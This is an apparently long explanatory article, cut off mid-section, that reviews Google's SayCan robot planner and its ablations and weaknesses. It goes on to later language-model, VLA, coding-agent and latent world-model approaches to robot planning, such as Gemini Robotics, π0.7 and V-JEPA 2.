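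An earlier round of tests used FLAN, a smaller language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. With FLAN, 70% of plans were correct and the robot completed 61% of instructions. In *Towards Helpful Robots*, Google's own account of the project, Ichter and Hausman (2022) call the improvement with PaLM the first time that a gain in a language model had translated into a similar gain in robotics. The improvement was largest on long tasks. FLAN planned 47% of them correctly, and Everyday Robots, which built the robots, reports a rise of 26 points with PaLM.

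The 13-point rise in execution from FLAN to PaLM seems to come from the robot having more good plans to follow, although Everyday Robots also describes it as an improvement in carrying out low-level skills. With FLAN, the robot completed about 87% of the tasks it had planned correctly, almost the same share as with PaLM.

The skills completed few instructions without the language model. When the team gave the imitation-trained policy the whole instruction as if it were a skill label, it completed none of the 101. When they instead matched each instruction to the most similar command the policy had learned, it completed 9%, all of them single-action instructions.

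Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's planning errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates, which would be about ten and six of the 16 failed plans. They give the same split for FLAN, which had nearly twice as many failures, so the match may be a coincidence or an outdated figure. Most failures on long tasks came from stopping too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. SayCan also struggled with negation ("something that isn't an apple") and with vague references such as a drink with caffeine. With FLAN, it failed to "bring me two sodas" but managed "bring me two different sodas".

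These results are now mainly of historical interest, although robotics papers still compare their methods with SayCan. For example, *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) includes it among eight baselines, alongside GPT-5.

### How much the success estimates contributed

To find out what the success estimates added, the team tested two versions without them. One chose the label with the highest language-model score. The other let the language model write each step freely and used a sentence encoder to match it to the nearest skill. The table gives the share of correct plans on all 101 instructions and on the 11 that depend on the robot's current state.

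| Version | All, PaLM | All, FLAN | State-dependent, PaLM | State-dependent, FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 84% | 70% | 64% | 64% |
| Language-model score only | 67% | 38% | 18% | 18% |
| Free generation, matched to skills | 74% | 43% | 36% | 0% |

Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that grounding "nearly doubles the performance" over baselines without it. This fits the FLAN results, where success estimates raised the planning rate from 38% to 70%, but not the PaLM results. With PaLM, the rate rose from 67% with scoring alone to 84%, an increase of about a quarter. Free generation was the stronger baseline at 74%, so the increase over it was only about a seventh. Ichter and Hausman's claim that grounding "nearly halves errors" is closer. With PaLM, the share of failed plans fell from 33% to 16% compared with scoring alone, and by a little under 40% compared with free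 generation.

The better the language model, the less the success estimates added overall. PaLM without them (67%) did almost as well as FLAN with them (70%). One possible reason appears in FLAN's results on instructions that spell out the steps, such as "How would you pick up the apple and move it to the trash". FLAN planned all 15 of these correctly with success estimates, but only 20% without them. The first action the example names is "pick up", so a language model that follows the wording will probably choose to pick up the apple before finding it. A stronger model can learn from the examples in the prompt that finding usually comes first, so it needs less correction.

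On the state-dependent instructions, though, the better language model made no difference to SayCan or to scoring alone. Several of these instructions are the same request from different starting points. The person asks the robot to put the coke can on the far counter, and the robot might be with the person, at the table, or already at the far counter with the can in its gripper. The right first step is different each time, and a language model that receives only the words cannot tell which one is right. This is the study's best evidence that feasibility grounding supplies information that better text training would not. But there were only 11 such instructions, of which SayCan planned seven correctly (64%), scoring alone planned two (18%), and free generation with PaLM planned four.

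SayCan still failed on about a third of them. Ahn and colleagues generally attribute these failures to mistaken success estimates. The hand-set values probably contributed, since "put down" gets 1.0 whether the robot is holding a sponge, a can or nothing.

Free generation had a different weakness, which SayCan avoids by scoring labels. When asked for a drink and a snack to recover from a workout, the language model sensibly wrote "find a drink", but the sentence encoder matched that phrase to "find a coke can" because it had no access to the rest of the request. With scoring, the language model evaluates each label given the whole instruction. In the corresponding SayCan run, the robot brought water and an apple.

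### Success from the present state only

SayCan estimates each skill's chance of success from the robot's current state. The value function for "pick up the sponge" doesn't indicate whether the robot could then carry out the next skill. SayCan recomputes the estimates after each skill, which helps, but by then an earlier step may have made a later one impossible. To put such steps in the right order, SayCan relies on what the language model has learned from text and from the examples in its prompt.

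*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters. In one task, a robot must use a hook to pull a box into reach before picking it up. The robot can hold the hook in many places, but only some of them leave enough of the hook free to reach the box. A skill that has learned only to grasp hooks will use whichever grip is easiest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the easiest grip succeeds 95% of the time but then leaves a 10% chance of pulling the box in, while a more awkward grip succeeds 80% of the time and leaves an 85% chance. The chance of completing both steps is 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10 with the easiest grip and 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 with the awkward one. Judging only from the present state, the robot would choose the easiest grip.

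Lin and colleagues avoid this by giving each skill a dynamics model, a small world model that predicts the state after the skill. Their planner evaluates the second skill from the state it predicts after the first, and so on, and it looks for the grips and positions that maximise the product

Q(s₁, a₁) · Q(s₂, a₂) · … · Q(s_H, a_H)

where a₁ is the grip or position for the first skill, and s₂ onwards are predicted states. SayCan in effect looks at the first factor only.

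Lin and colleagues compared their planner with their own version of SayCan on six tabletop tasks, each with ten random layouts. Both used the same skills and value functions. To save computing time, their SayCan scored only a shortlist of skills that the language model suggested. On the first two tasks, which needed long sequences of dependent steps, it completed between 50% and 80% of the subgoals but never finished more than 20% of the attempts. It made progress until it reached a step that an earlier choice had made impossible. They report an overall success rate of 82% for their planner, against 13% for earlier language-based methods.

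They chose these tasks because the steps depend on one another geometrically, so 13% is not a fair estimate of how SayCan would do in an ordinary kitchen. Carrying a can to a counter rarely depends on exactly how the gripper holds it. They also assumed that the robot knew the positions of all the relevant objects. However, SayCan had the advantage of being able to choose a new skill after a failure, while their planner could not ask the language model for a new plan. Inner Monologue, a successor to SayCan, feeds descriptions of what happened back to the language model. A version of it did about as badly, so this feedback did not make up for the lack of predictions about the next few steps.

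The study found two other weaknesses in SayCan's scoring. SayCan has to compare "done" with every other skill at each step. When Lin and colleagues replaced this comparison in their own planner with a goal that the language model states in advance, success rose by 10%. The language model also tended to favour phrases that appeared recently in the prompt, which sometimes made the robot loop through feasible but pointless skills.

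Despite these criticisms, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) keeps SayCan's basic idea of multiplying a skill's usefulness by its feasibility, but it makes both factors depend on the steps already in the plan.

### The one-armed robot and the drawer

The order of steps comes from text, so a plan can be correct even if the robot fails to carry it out. In a smaller trial, Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing a drawer, with examples in the prompt, and ran 21 queries. Every plan was correct, but the robot carried out only seven of them (33%).

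The robot has one arm with one gripper, so to move a can from the counter into a closed drawer, it has to open the drawer before it picks up the can. At the start, both "open the drawer" and "pick up the can" might be feasible. SayCan estimates each skill's chance of success only from the current state, so its estimates can't show that picking up the can first will prevent the robot from opening the drawer.

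The correct order came from the examples in the prompt. The success estimate for the drawer would not have detected a mistake in the order, since it was a rule that checked only whether the robot was next to the drawer. The robot would have got a high estimate for opening the drawer even with the can already in its gripper. The perfect planning score therefore shows that a language model can reproduce a sequence demonstrated in text, but it is weak evidence that the system could work out the order for an unfamiliar object without an example.

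The low execution rate is a separate problem. The plans were right, but the robot had to carry out several manipulation skills in a row, and an error in any of them could ruin the task. If five skills each worked 80% of the time, independently, the sequence would work 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. SayCan never computes this kind of product, so it could not detect that a plan with five reasonable-looking steps would probably fail.

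Ahn and colleagues call the range and quality of the skills the system's main bottleneck. The language model can choose only from the listed skills, a restriction that *ConceptBot* (2025) describes as a closed vocabulary. If the robot has not been trained to wipe, SayCan cannot make it wipe the table. Adding a skill requires a policy, a label, a success estimate and usually an example in the prompt. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that SayCan also cannot improve its low-level skills by reflecting on what went wrong, so a robot that fumbles a drawer will keep doing so until engineers retrain the skill.

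## How later language planners take in the physical world

In SayCan, the language model received no data from the robot's sensors, and the state of the kitchen affected the plan only through the success estimates. Later designs used physical information in more ways. Some included it in the prompt or used it to help choose each word, others gave the language model camera images, and since 2023 many have used a single network that is also trained to produce the robot's movements.

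### From text reports to motor commands

*Inner Monologue* (2022) made the smallest change, which was to add short text reports to the language model's prompt after each skill. The reports include information such as whether the skill succeeded or which objects are in view, and the model still outputs the next skill. If the robot drops the sponge, the prompt records the failure, so the model can select the pick-up skill again. In a kitchen where people deliberately interfered with the robot's work, *Inner Monologue* completed more tasks than SayCan.

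*Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) applies the physical score while the language model is still writing. It chooses each word w to maximise

p(w | instruction, text so far) · p(text so far + w | state)

where the second factor comes from a separate model of what is possible, safe or preferred. After "pick up the", the word "sponge" scores badly if no sponge is in reach. Unlike SayCan, this planner can write phrases that nobody listed, and it solved long tasks in simulation and in a real kitchen. The robot still needs a policy that can carry the phrases out.

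SayCan also had no measure of whether a feasible skill brought it closer to the goal. *SayCanPay* (Hazra and colleagues, 2023) adds a third score, learned from expert plans, that estimates this progress. The score is highest for the action that completes the task and lower for useful actions further from the end. SayCanPay then uses all three scores to search over sequences of candidate actions for a plan. In simulated household and tabletop tasks, the plans were generally better than those made without the third score.

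PaLM-E (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) adds camera images to the language model's input. An image encoder turns each image into vectors of the same kind the model uses for words, and the model generates the next step from a mixture of the two. This addresses SayCan's trouble with requests whose right first step depends on where things are. The main finding was that training on web data and several robots' data together worked better than training on one robot's data alone.

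Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, combined planner and skills in a single network. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares its importance for robotics to that of GPT-3 for language models. Google took a network that already handled images and text and trained it to write robot actions as strings of numbers, each standing for one of 256 steps along one dimension of arm movement. A network that turns images and an instruction into robot actions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. With objects, backgrounds and surroundings absent from the robot data, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It could act on words that no demonstration had contained, but its movements still came from the demonstrations, so it addressed SayCan's closed vocabulary more than its narrow range of skills.

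### A reasoning model that directs a VLA

Many current systems again split the work between two networks, but both are now built on models trained on text and images. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family, a reasoning model called ER makes the plan and a VLA moves the robot. ER stands for "embodied reasoning", which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) defines to include spatial and temporal reasoning, intuitive physics, causality and affordances. Of these, SayCan dealt only with affordances, which it handled outside the language model.

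*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the July 2026 version. A developer declares the robot's controllers as tools, such as a VLA, a navigation function or both, and streams video and speech to the model. ER 2 plans the steps, sends each one to a tool and monitors the video while the robot works, then decides whether to move on, adjust or retry. The loop resembles SayCan's, but the planner gives the VLA free-text instructions instead of choosing from a list, and it can detect a spill or a slip while a skill is still running.

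In one of Google DeepMind's tests, ER 2 assigns each frame of a video to one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. It gets 57.4% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. It does much better at finding the frame in which a particular event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. This is far more feedback than SayCan had, but an error of about a second is still large for a task like pouring coffee.

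Later planners still have to judge, as SayCan did, whether the robot can do something now. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that includes tests of whether the reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is unsure. SayCan used a trained value function, at least for picking things up, while a reasoning model has to judge from what it sees and what it knows about the robot. The reasoning model can consider tasks that have no trained value function, but its judgement may fit the particular robot less closely.

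The VLAs have improved too. Parada describes a humanoid that responds to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf" by walking to the table, picking up the can, carrying it to the shelves and putting it in the bin. A smaller version of the model, which runs on the robot itself, can typically adapt to a new two-armed body with fewer than 200 examples. SayCan's policy needed 68,000 demonstrations, though it had no comparable network to start from.

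Google DeepMind released the next VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, and success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Among the individual results in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and success at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%. Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, the closest of these tasks to cleaning up a spill, rose from 0% to 52%.

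The same VLA and an ER model controlled a humanoid robot in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robot took metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. ER tracked the workflow, and the VLA moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind reports 96% success but, as 凤凰网 points out, has not disclosed the number of trials or how long the task took. If the 96% counts each bracket separately and errors are independent, the robot would get a set of ten entirely right about 66% of the time.

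### Subtasks, pictures and coaching

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for robots, uses a similar division of labour. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters. Brian Ichter and Karol Hausman, who presented SayCan for Google in 2022, co-wrote the paper.

For a request such as "clean the kitchen", a high-level policy writes the next subtask, perhaps "open the fridge door". A separate image generator, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, uses the subtask and the current camera views to draw what the cameras should see once the subtask is done. The VLA receives the subtask, the generated pictures and the camera views, and outputs the next 50 small movements, about a second's worth on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the VLA produces a new set. The generator redraws the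 pictures when the subtask changes or after four seconds.

The generated pictures help because they show details of gripping that words leave out. A picture of the open fridge door with the gripper on it shows how to hold the handle, which "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. The pictures also help the robot do tasks that differ from its training data, in which robots took food from the fridge and put it in the microwave, never the reverse. When the team asked for the reverse, the pictures were critical to success.

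The prompt also contains labels for speed, quality and mistakes. During training these describe what happened in each recording, so the team can include clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them. At run time the prompt always specifies the highest quality and no mistakes. With these labels, the model kept improving as the team added lower-quality recordings of laundry folding, which could make it worse when the labels were left out.

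Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. In one case, the model succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the team had collected no laundry data. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

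Adding a skill is also easier than it was with SayCan. A person can talk the robot step by step through a new job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team then trains the high-level policy on those spoken steps, without recording any new arm movements. On five tasks, the trained system did roughly as well alone as with a live coach. Ai and colleagues caution that their data is so large and varied that they can't be certain which tasks are new. Similar kitchen appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' robot data.

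Commercial users still collect their own demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service, opened in October, that lets other firms fine-tune the company's latest models. The firms record demonstrations, train, test on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one robot maker got an arm to smooth the edges of metal parts. So a written skill list is no longer necessary, but reliable performance at a particular job often still depends on data from that job.

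### Agents that write the robot's program

A language model can also write a program that controls the robot. A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can express "keep wiping until the camera shows no puddle", which SayCan's sequences of labels could not. In Code as Policies, an early system, the language model wrote code that called functions for seeing and moving, and the code then ran without further decisions from the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes this as replacing a choice among predefined skills with executable policies.

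The skill list became a library of functions. *SimEX* (2026) notes that writing robot code in one pass often works only if people supply well-designed functions for perception, motion planning and grasping. According to *CaP-X* (2026), most coding-agent work on robots still relies on such functions, and they contain much of the structure of the task. For example, a "grasp object" function already solves much of the problem of picking up a sponge. *CaP-X* therefore tests models at several levels of abstraction, down to control of individual joints.

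Newer agents write some of these functions themselves. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), an agent writes and checks its own tools, and a frontier model then decides which complete motion to run next. The model can therefore react to the result of each motion without choosing every small movement. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026), one model writes a controller and another improves it until it passes a set of software tests. The finished controller then runs without a language model, which avoids delays and random errors from the model during operation. However, the quality of the controller is limited by the tests, and tests written for sponges may not cover handling a glass.

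Some of the strongest general models can also control a robot directly, with no VLA and no prepared skills. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, throwing away rubbish by setting targets for a robot's arms, torso and wheeled base. The model also opened doors, drove through them and fetched a cup from a cabinet. The case studies were chosen to show what the model can do, so they don't indicate how often it succeeds.

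In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report agents' success rates on simulated robot tasks. They built 411 tasks and adapted 745 from existing robotics benchmarks, for a total of 1,156 tasks on 47 robots. Each agent could choose whether to control the robot directly, write a program or train a policy. The team tested eight agents on a core set of 456 hard tasks, with up to three versions of each task. In the Standard version, the agent gets only sensor readings and usually can't reset the scene, but the simulation waits while the agent thinks. In the Realtime version, the simulation keeps running while the agent thinks. In the Privileged version, the agent can read the simulator's exact state and reset the simulator as often as it likes before submitting an answer.

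| Agent | Standard, 456 tasks | Privileged, 391 tasks | Realtime, 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24% | 43% | 9% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10% | 38% | 7% |

The three columns cover different sets of tasks. On the 391 tasks that have both versions, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with privileges and 30% without. On the 54 tasks with a Realtime version, it solved 23 when the simulation waited and 17 when it didn't.

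These figures understate what the agents can do on robot tasks in general. Wang and colleagues removed tasks they judged easy and most of those a smaller OpenAI model had already solved, which may have biased the set against GPT-6 Astra in particular. Each agent also had only one attempt at each test. SayCan could not have attempted many of the tasks, such as untying knots and playing football.

Most failed attempts went wrong at the first stage of a task. In an example from Wang and colleagues, putting a tomato into a closed fridge requires opening the fridge, putting the tomato inside and closing the door. An agent can fail before opening the fridge by dropping the tomato. The weaker agents often didn't even make the object contact that a stage required. For these agents, as for SayCan, producing a sensible sequence of steps is probably not the main difficulty.

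In the football task, agents with a graphics processor and a training library used them to train a policy, and only trained policies won. A language model is too slow to choose each movement against a moving opponent, so the agent's best option was to train a policy that could act faster than it could.

### Written reasoning in place of two scores

People could see from SayCan's two scores why the robot chose a skill. A VLA's movements are harder to explain because it computes them from millions or billions of internal numbers, so developers have trained some VLAs to write out their reasoning before they act. Google DeepMind (2025) presents this as a feature of Gemini Robotics 1.5 and says it helps robots complete complex tasks more transparently.

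A VLA's written plan explains its movement only if the plan helped produce that movement. A VLA might write "move the glass aside, then wipe" and sweep the glass off the table. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this the embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap, a mismatch between the written plan and what the movements bring about. The mismatch can occur even when the plan is good. The network learned from examples of both plans and movements, but it may not have learned to connect the two in an unfamiliar scene.

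Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, are concerned with a less visible problem, in which the text and the action agree but the reasoning in between doesn't fit the scene or is incoherent. They trained a critic to score whether the written steps match what the robot observes and follow from one another, and used the score as a reward. On a synthetic test set of rare situations, the resulting policy was 1.6 times as responsive to the changed circumstances as a leading alternative. This suggests that better reasoning text can improve behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the text caused any particular movement, because the critic scores only the quality of the reasoning, not what happens inside the network.

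### Whether any of these systems predicts before it acts

SayCan could not work out that picking up a can would stop a one-armed robot from opening a drawer. Doing so requires a system to predict the result of an action before taking it and change its choice accordingly. A reasoning model such as ER 2 can produce this prediction as text, for example that the gripper will be full. But the loop that Hansen and Xu describe has no step that generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each and compares them.

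The image generator in π0.7 is closer to a way of giving the goal as a picture than to an explicit world model, although it resembles a predictor and Ai and colleagues call it a world model. It takes in the camera views, the subtask and the labels for quality and mistakes, but no proposed movement. So it predicts what the scene should look like if the subtask goes well, not what a particular movement would do. If asked for a dry table, it would presumably generate an image of one whether or not the gripper was about to knock over a glass.

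Coding agents with a simulator do predict in the full sense. In the Privileged version of the *Embodied First Exam*, an agent can try a movement, see what happens, then reset the scene and try another before committing to an answer. Engineers wrote the simulator, so the agent didn't have to learn the physics. Wang and colleagues found that resets helped GPT-6 Astra more than knowing the exact positions of objects did, so most of the advantage seems to come from rehearsal. A robot in a real kitchen can't rehearse with a glass unless it has a good enough model of how glasses behave.

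A VLA may also learn to predict without being designed to. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) points out that a network can learn to output the demonstrated action without explicitly learning how the scene will change. But training often produces abilities it doesn't require. The Sokoban agent DRC, for example, developed a planner from reward alone.

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in an openly available VLA. They represented successive states as vectors, subtracted each from the next, and trained small networks called probes to recover the difference from the VLA's internal activity. The probes did better than baselines that used only the state vectors, and there were hints that the ability grew during training. Molinari and colleagues conclude that the VLA contains an internal world model.

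That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A network about to move the arm left has to encode "left" somewhere, and a probe could use that to work out much of how the next scene will differ. The information might then be a by-product of the decision rather than something the network used to reach it. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers could read a predicted future from the network, and if that prediction changed appropriately when they substituted a different action. They would then have to alter or erase the prediction and find that the robot's choice changed in the way the alteration implied. A behavioural test, such as the hook-and-box task from *Text2Motion*, would also help, provided no demonstration contained the awkward grip.

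Researchers have tried the erasing step on networks that they deliberately trained to predict. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) studies world action models, which are trained to predict future video as well as to produce actions. The researchers removed the directions in the network's activity that carried information about the future, from four neighbouring layers at a time, to help test how much the action part relied on them. It used them only weakly, which shows that a network can contain a prediction that has little effect on its actions.

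Prediction can still be useful in training. One method in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) attaches a small extra network trained to match the VLA's representation of the current image to a representation of later ones. The developers discard this network before deployment, hoping the VLA has learned what it needs. *Fast-WAM* (2026) found that a model trained with video prediction performed about as well when it skipped generating the future at run time, while removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. This suggests that the benefit comes mostly from what the network learns in training rather than from predicting the future at run time.

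*iWAM* (2026) found the same on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks and in unseen surroundings Fast-WAM did much worse than a model that generated the future before acting. This would make sense if a network can rely on something like habit in situations it has practised but needs an explicit prediction in new ones. The result also means that a VLA's success on tasks close to its training data is weak evidence of whether it predicts anything.

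Some VLAs now keep the prediction at run time. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) first interprets the scene and the instruction, then predicts a series of future latent states, and finally works out the movements. Because the prediction comes before the action, the network can select movements that would bring about the predicted future, but this order gives it no way to compare where two candidate movements would lead.

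## How a system plans by predicting outcomes in a learned world model

To compare where two candidate movements would lead, a system needs a world model that takes a proposed action as input and a way to choose between the predictions. The usual way is model-predictive control, in which the robot carries out only the start of the best plan before planning again. Engineers already used this method with models they had written by hand. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes on LeCun's 2022 proposal, describes his design as much the same method with a learned model.

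### The planning loop

For a robot arm with a camera, one round of planning goes like this:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into a latent state z, and a picture of the goal into a latent state z_g.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T.
3. The world model predicts the latent state after a₁, uses that prediction as the starting point for a₂, and continues to the end of the sequence.
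4. The planner measures the distance between the last predicted state and z_g.
5. It tries other sequences until it has used up its computing budget.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, the camera takes a new image, and the loop repeats.

Steps 2 to 5 look for the sequence that solves

a* = argmin over a₁, …, a_T of ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z) − z_g‖₁

where P is the world model run forward T times, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two vectors, number by number. The formula contains no skill and no task, so a new goal changes only z_g.

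A common way to find the minimum is the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeated sampling. The planner keeps a bell curve for each number in each action and draws many action sequences at random from these curves. It scores the sequences with the world model, keeps the best few, and resets each curve's average and spread to match them. After several rounds the curves are narrow, and their averages are the plan. Because the world model is a neural network, a planner can also compute how a small change in each action would change the distance to the goal, and adjust the actions by gradient descent.

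### Pushing a cup in two steps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cup stands at 0 cm, the target is at 12 cm, and the robot may push twice. The world model has learned that the cup moves 0.8 cm for each centimetre of push. The planner draws four sequences:

| First push | Second push | Predicted position | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 4 cm | 4.8 cm | 7.2 cm |
| 9 cm | 3 cm | 9.6 cm | 2.4 cm |
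| 6 cm | 8 cm | 11.2 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 8 cm | 9 cm | 13.6 cm | 1.6 cm |

It keeps the last two, whose averages are 7 cm and 8.5 cm. The model predicts that this pair would leave the cup at 12.4 cm, closer to the goal than any of the four. The next round samples around 7 cm and 8.5 cm with a smaller spread, and later rounds repeat the process.

Say the planner settles for pushes of 7 and 8.5 cm. The model predicts that the first push will bring the cup to 5.6 cm, but when the robot pushes, the cup slips and the camera shows it at 4.6 cm. The planned second push would now leave the cup short of the target, at 11.4 cm. Since the planner starts again from the new image, it lengthens the second push to about 9.25 cm, which should bring the cup to 12 cm.

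The model was wrong by 1 cm after a single push. Over a longer plan, such errors build up. If the model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and an existing error grows by a factor L from one step to the next, the error after n steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

With ε at 1 cm, this gives:

| Length of plan | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pushes | 1.8 cm | 2 cm | 2.2 cm |
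| 5 pushes | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 10 pushes | 4.5 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |

The value of L depends on the physics and the model. Pushing a cup into a corner tends to correct earlier errors, so L is below 1. Pushing it slightly off centre makes it turn, so the next push lands further off centre and L is above 1. These figures are worst cases, in which every error points the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, so with L at 1 they would typically total about 3 cm after ten pushes.

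Looking again after each push corrects the robot's estimate of where the cup is, but it doesn't make the rest of the new plan any more accurate. This matters little if the robot can choose a good first push by predicting one or two steps ahead, but a lot if the benefit of the right first action appears only ten steps later.

### LeCun's modules, and why they don't predict pixels

LeCun's proposal puts this loop inside a larger design, which has six modules in Dawid and LeCun's account. The actor proposes actions, the world model predicts their outcomes, and the cost module scores them. The cost module combines the trained critic, which estimates future cost, with a hard-wired intrinsic cost that represents basic needs such as avoiding pain or hunger. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and the configurator sets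 up the other modules for the task at hand.

The robot planners built so far are much simpler. They typically have perception, a world model and a search procedure, and they use the distance to a goal image in place of the cost module.

The world model in this design is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes both the observed input and the target, and learns to predict the target's encoding from the input's. The prediction error is a distance between latent states, so the network never has to generate future observations.

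Dawid and LeCun give two reasons for this. First, a scene usually has many possible futures, and a network that must output one image learns to output their blurry average. Second, most of the detail is irrelevant to any decision. A robot wiping a table needs to predict where the puddle goes, but not how light will reflect off each droplet. A JEPA's encoder can leave out unpredictable details.

Because the encoder is free to leave things out, it could output the same vector for every image, which would make the predictor always right but the model useless. Developers call this collapse and can prevent it in several ways, such as by adding a penalty that pushes the latent states apart.

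That penalty alone isn't always enough. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) trained a model on real robot videos in which the room and lighting changed between recordings. The background was easiest to predict, so the encoder kept it and discarded the robot. Plans made with this model scored zero. The team then added a small network trained to infer the action taken between two successive latent states, so the encoder had to keep track of the arm.

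In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) add the same kind of network and also tie the latent states to the robot's physical configuration and motion. The second addition improved planning on all four of their benchmark tasks. Prediction in a latent space therefore doesn't guarantee that the latent state contains what a planner needs. If the encoder omits a transparent glass because it is hard to see and rarely moves, the planner can't plan a path around the glass, however long it searches.

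### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran the best-known test of these ideas on real robots. They trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They removed patches from each video, and the network learned to predict the latent representation of the missing patches. Because the videos had no recorded actions, the network could predict missing parts of a scene but not the effect of a given arm movement.

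For that, the team froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. The recordings included failures and had no labels for task or success. An action is seven numbers that describe the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. A latent state in this system has about 360,000 numbers, compared with one number in the cup example above.

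Assran and colleagues then used the model to control robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that can take a picture of the goal as input. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
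| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a system that was not trained on the tasks. But each figure comes from 20 trials, so differences of 10 or 15 points mean little. The system even did better at picking up and placing the cup than at just grasping it, probably by chance or because of how the team specified the goals.

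The other baseline was Cosmos, a video-generation model that the team fine-tuned to predict the effects of arm movements. Cosmos needed four minutes to choose one action, so a single pick-and-place attempt took over an hour. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds on the same graphics card while scoring ten times as many candidates in each round, which works out to about 500 candidates a second, compared with three or four for Cosmos. In the laboratory where the team compared the two, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded with the cup 80% of the time and with the box 50%. The comparison shows that a world model's speed limits how much a planner can search with it, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of latent prediction, because the models differ in much more than whether they generate images of the future.

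Even 16 seconds is slow for one movement of at most 13 cm, and in the timing comparison the planner looked only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, the researchers divided the task into stages by supplying three goal images: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system worked toward the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. It used the world model to plan the arm's movements, but the researchers had already decided the order of the stages, a job SayCan gives to its language model.

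Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The robot's base was often out of view, and the model then could not reliably infer how directions in the image corresponded to directions of movement.

### Subgoals that the model predicts

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) shows how much those intermediate pictures contributed. The V-JEPA 2-AC planner failed every pick-and-place trial when it was given only the final picture.

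This is because picking something up requires the robot to move away from the goal before moving towards it. Suppose the goal picture shows the cup on the right with the gripper beside it. Moving the gripper directly to the right makes the scene look more like the picture, while going left to fetch the cup makes it look less so, and a planner that looks only a short way ahead won't fetch the cup. Looking further ahead would help in principle, but the search becomes enormous. With ten possible movements per step, there are 10¹⁶ possible 16-step plans.

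The remedy in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* is a second world model that takes larger steps. It predicts how the scene will look after a whole stretch of movement, which a learned encoder summarises in four numbers called a macro-action. Planning then has two levels:

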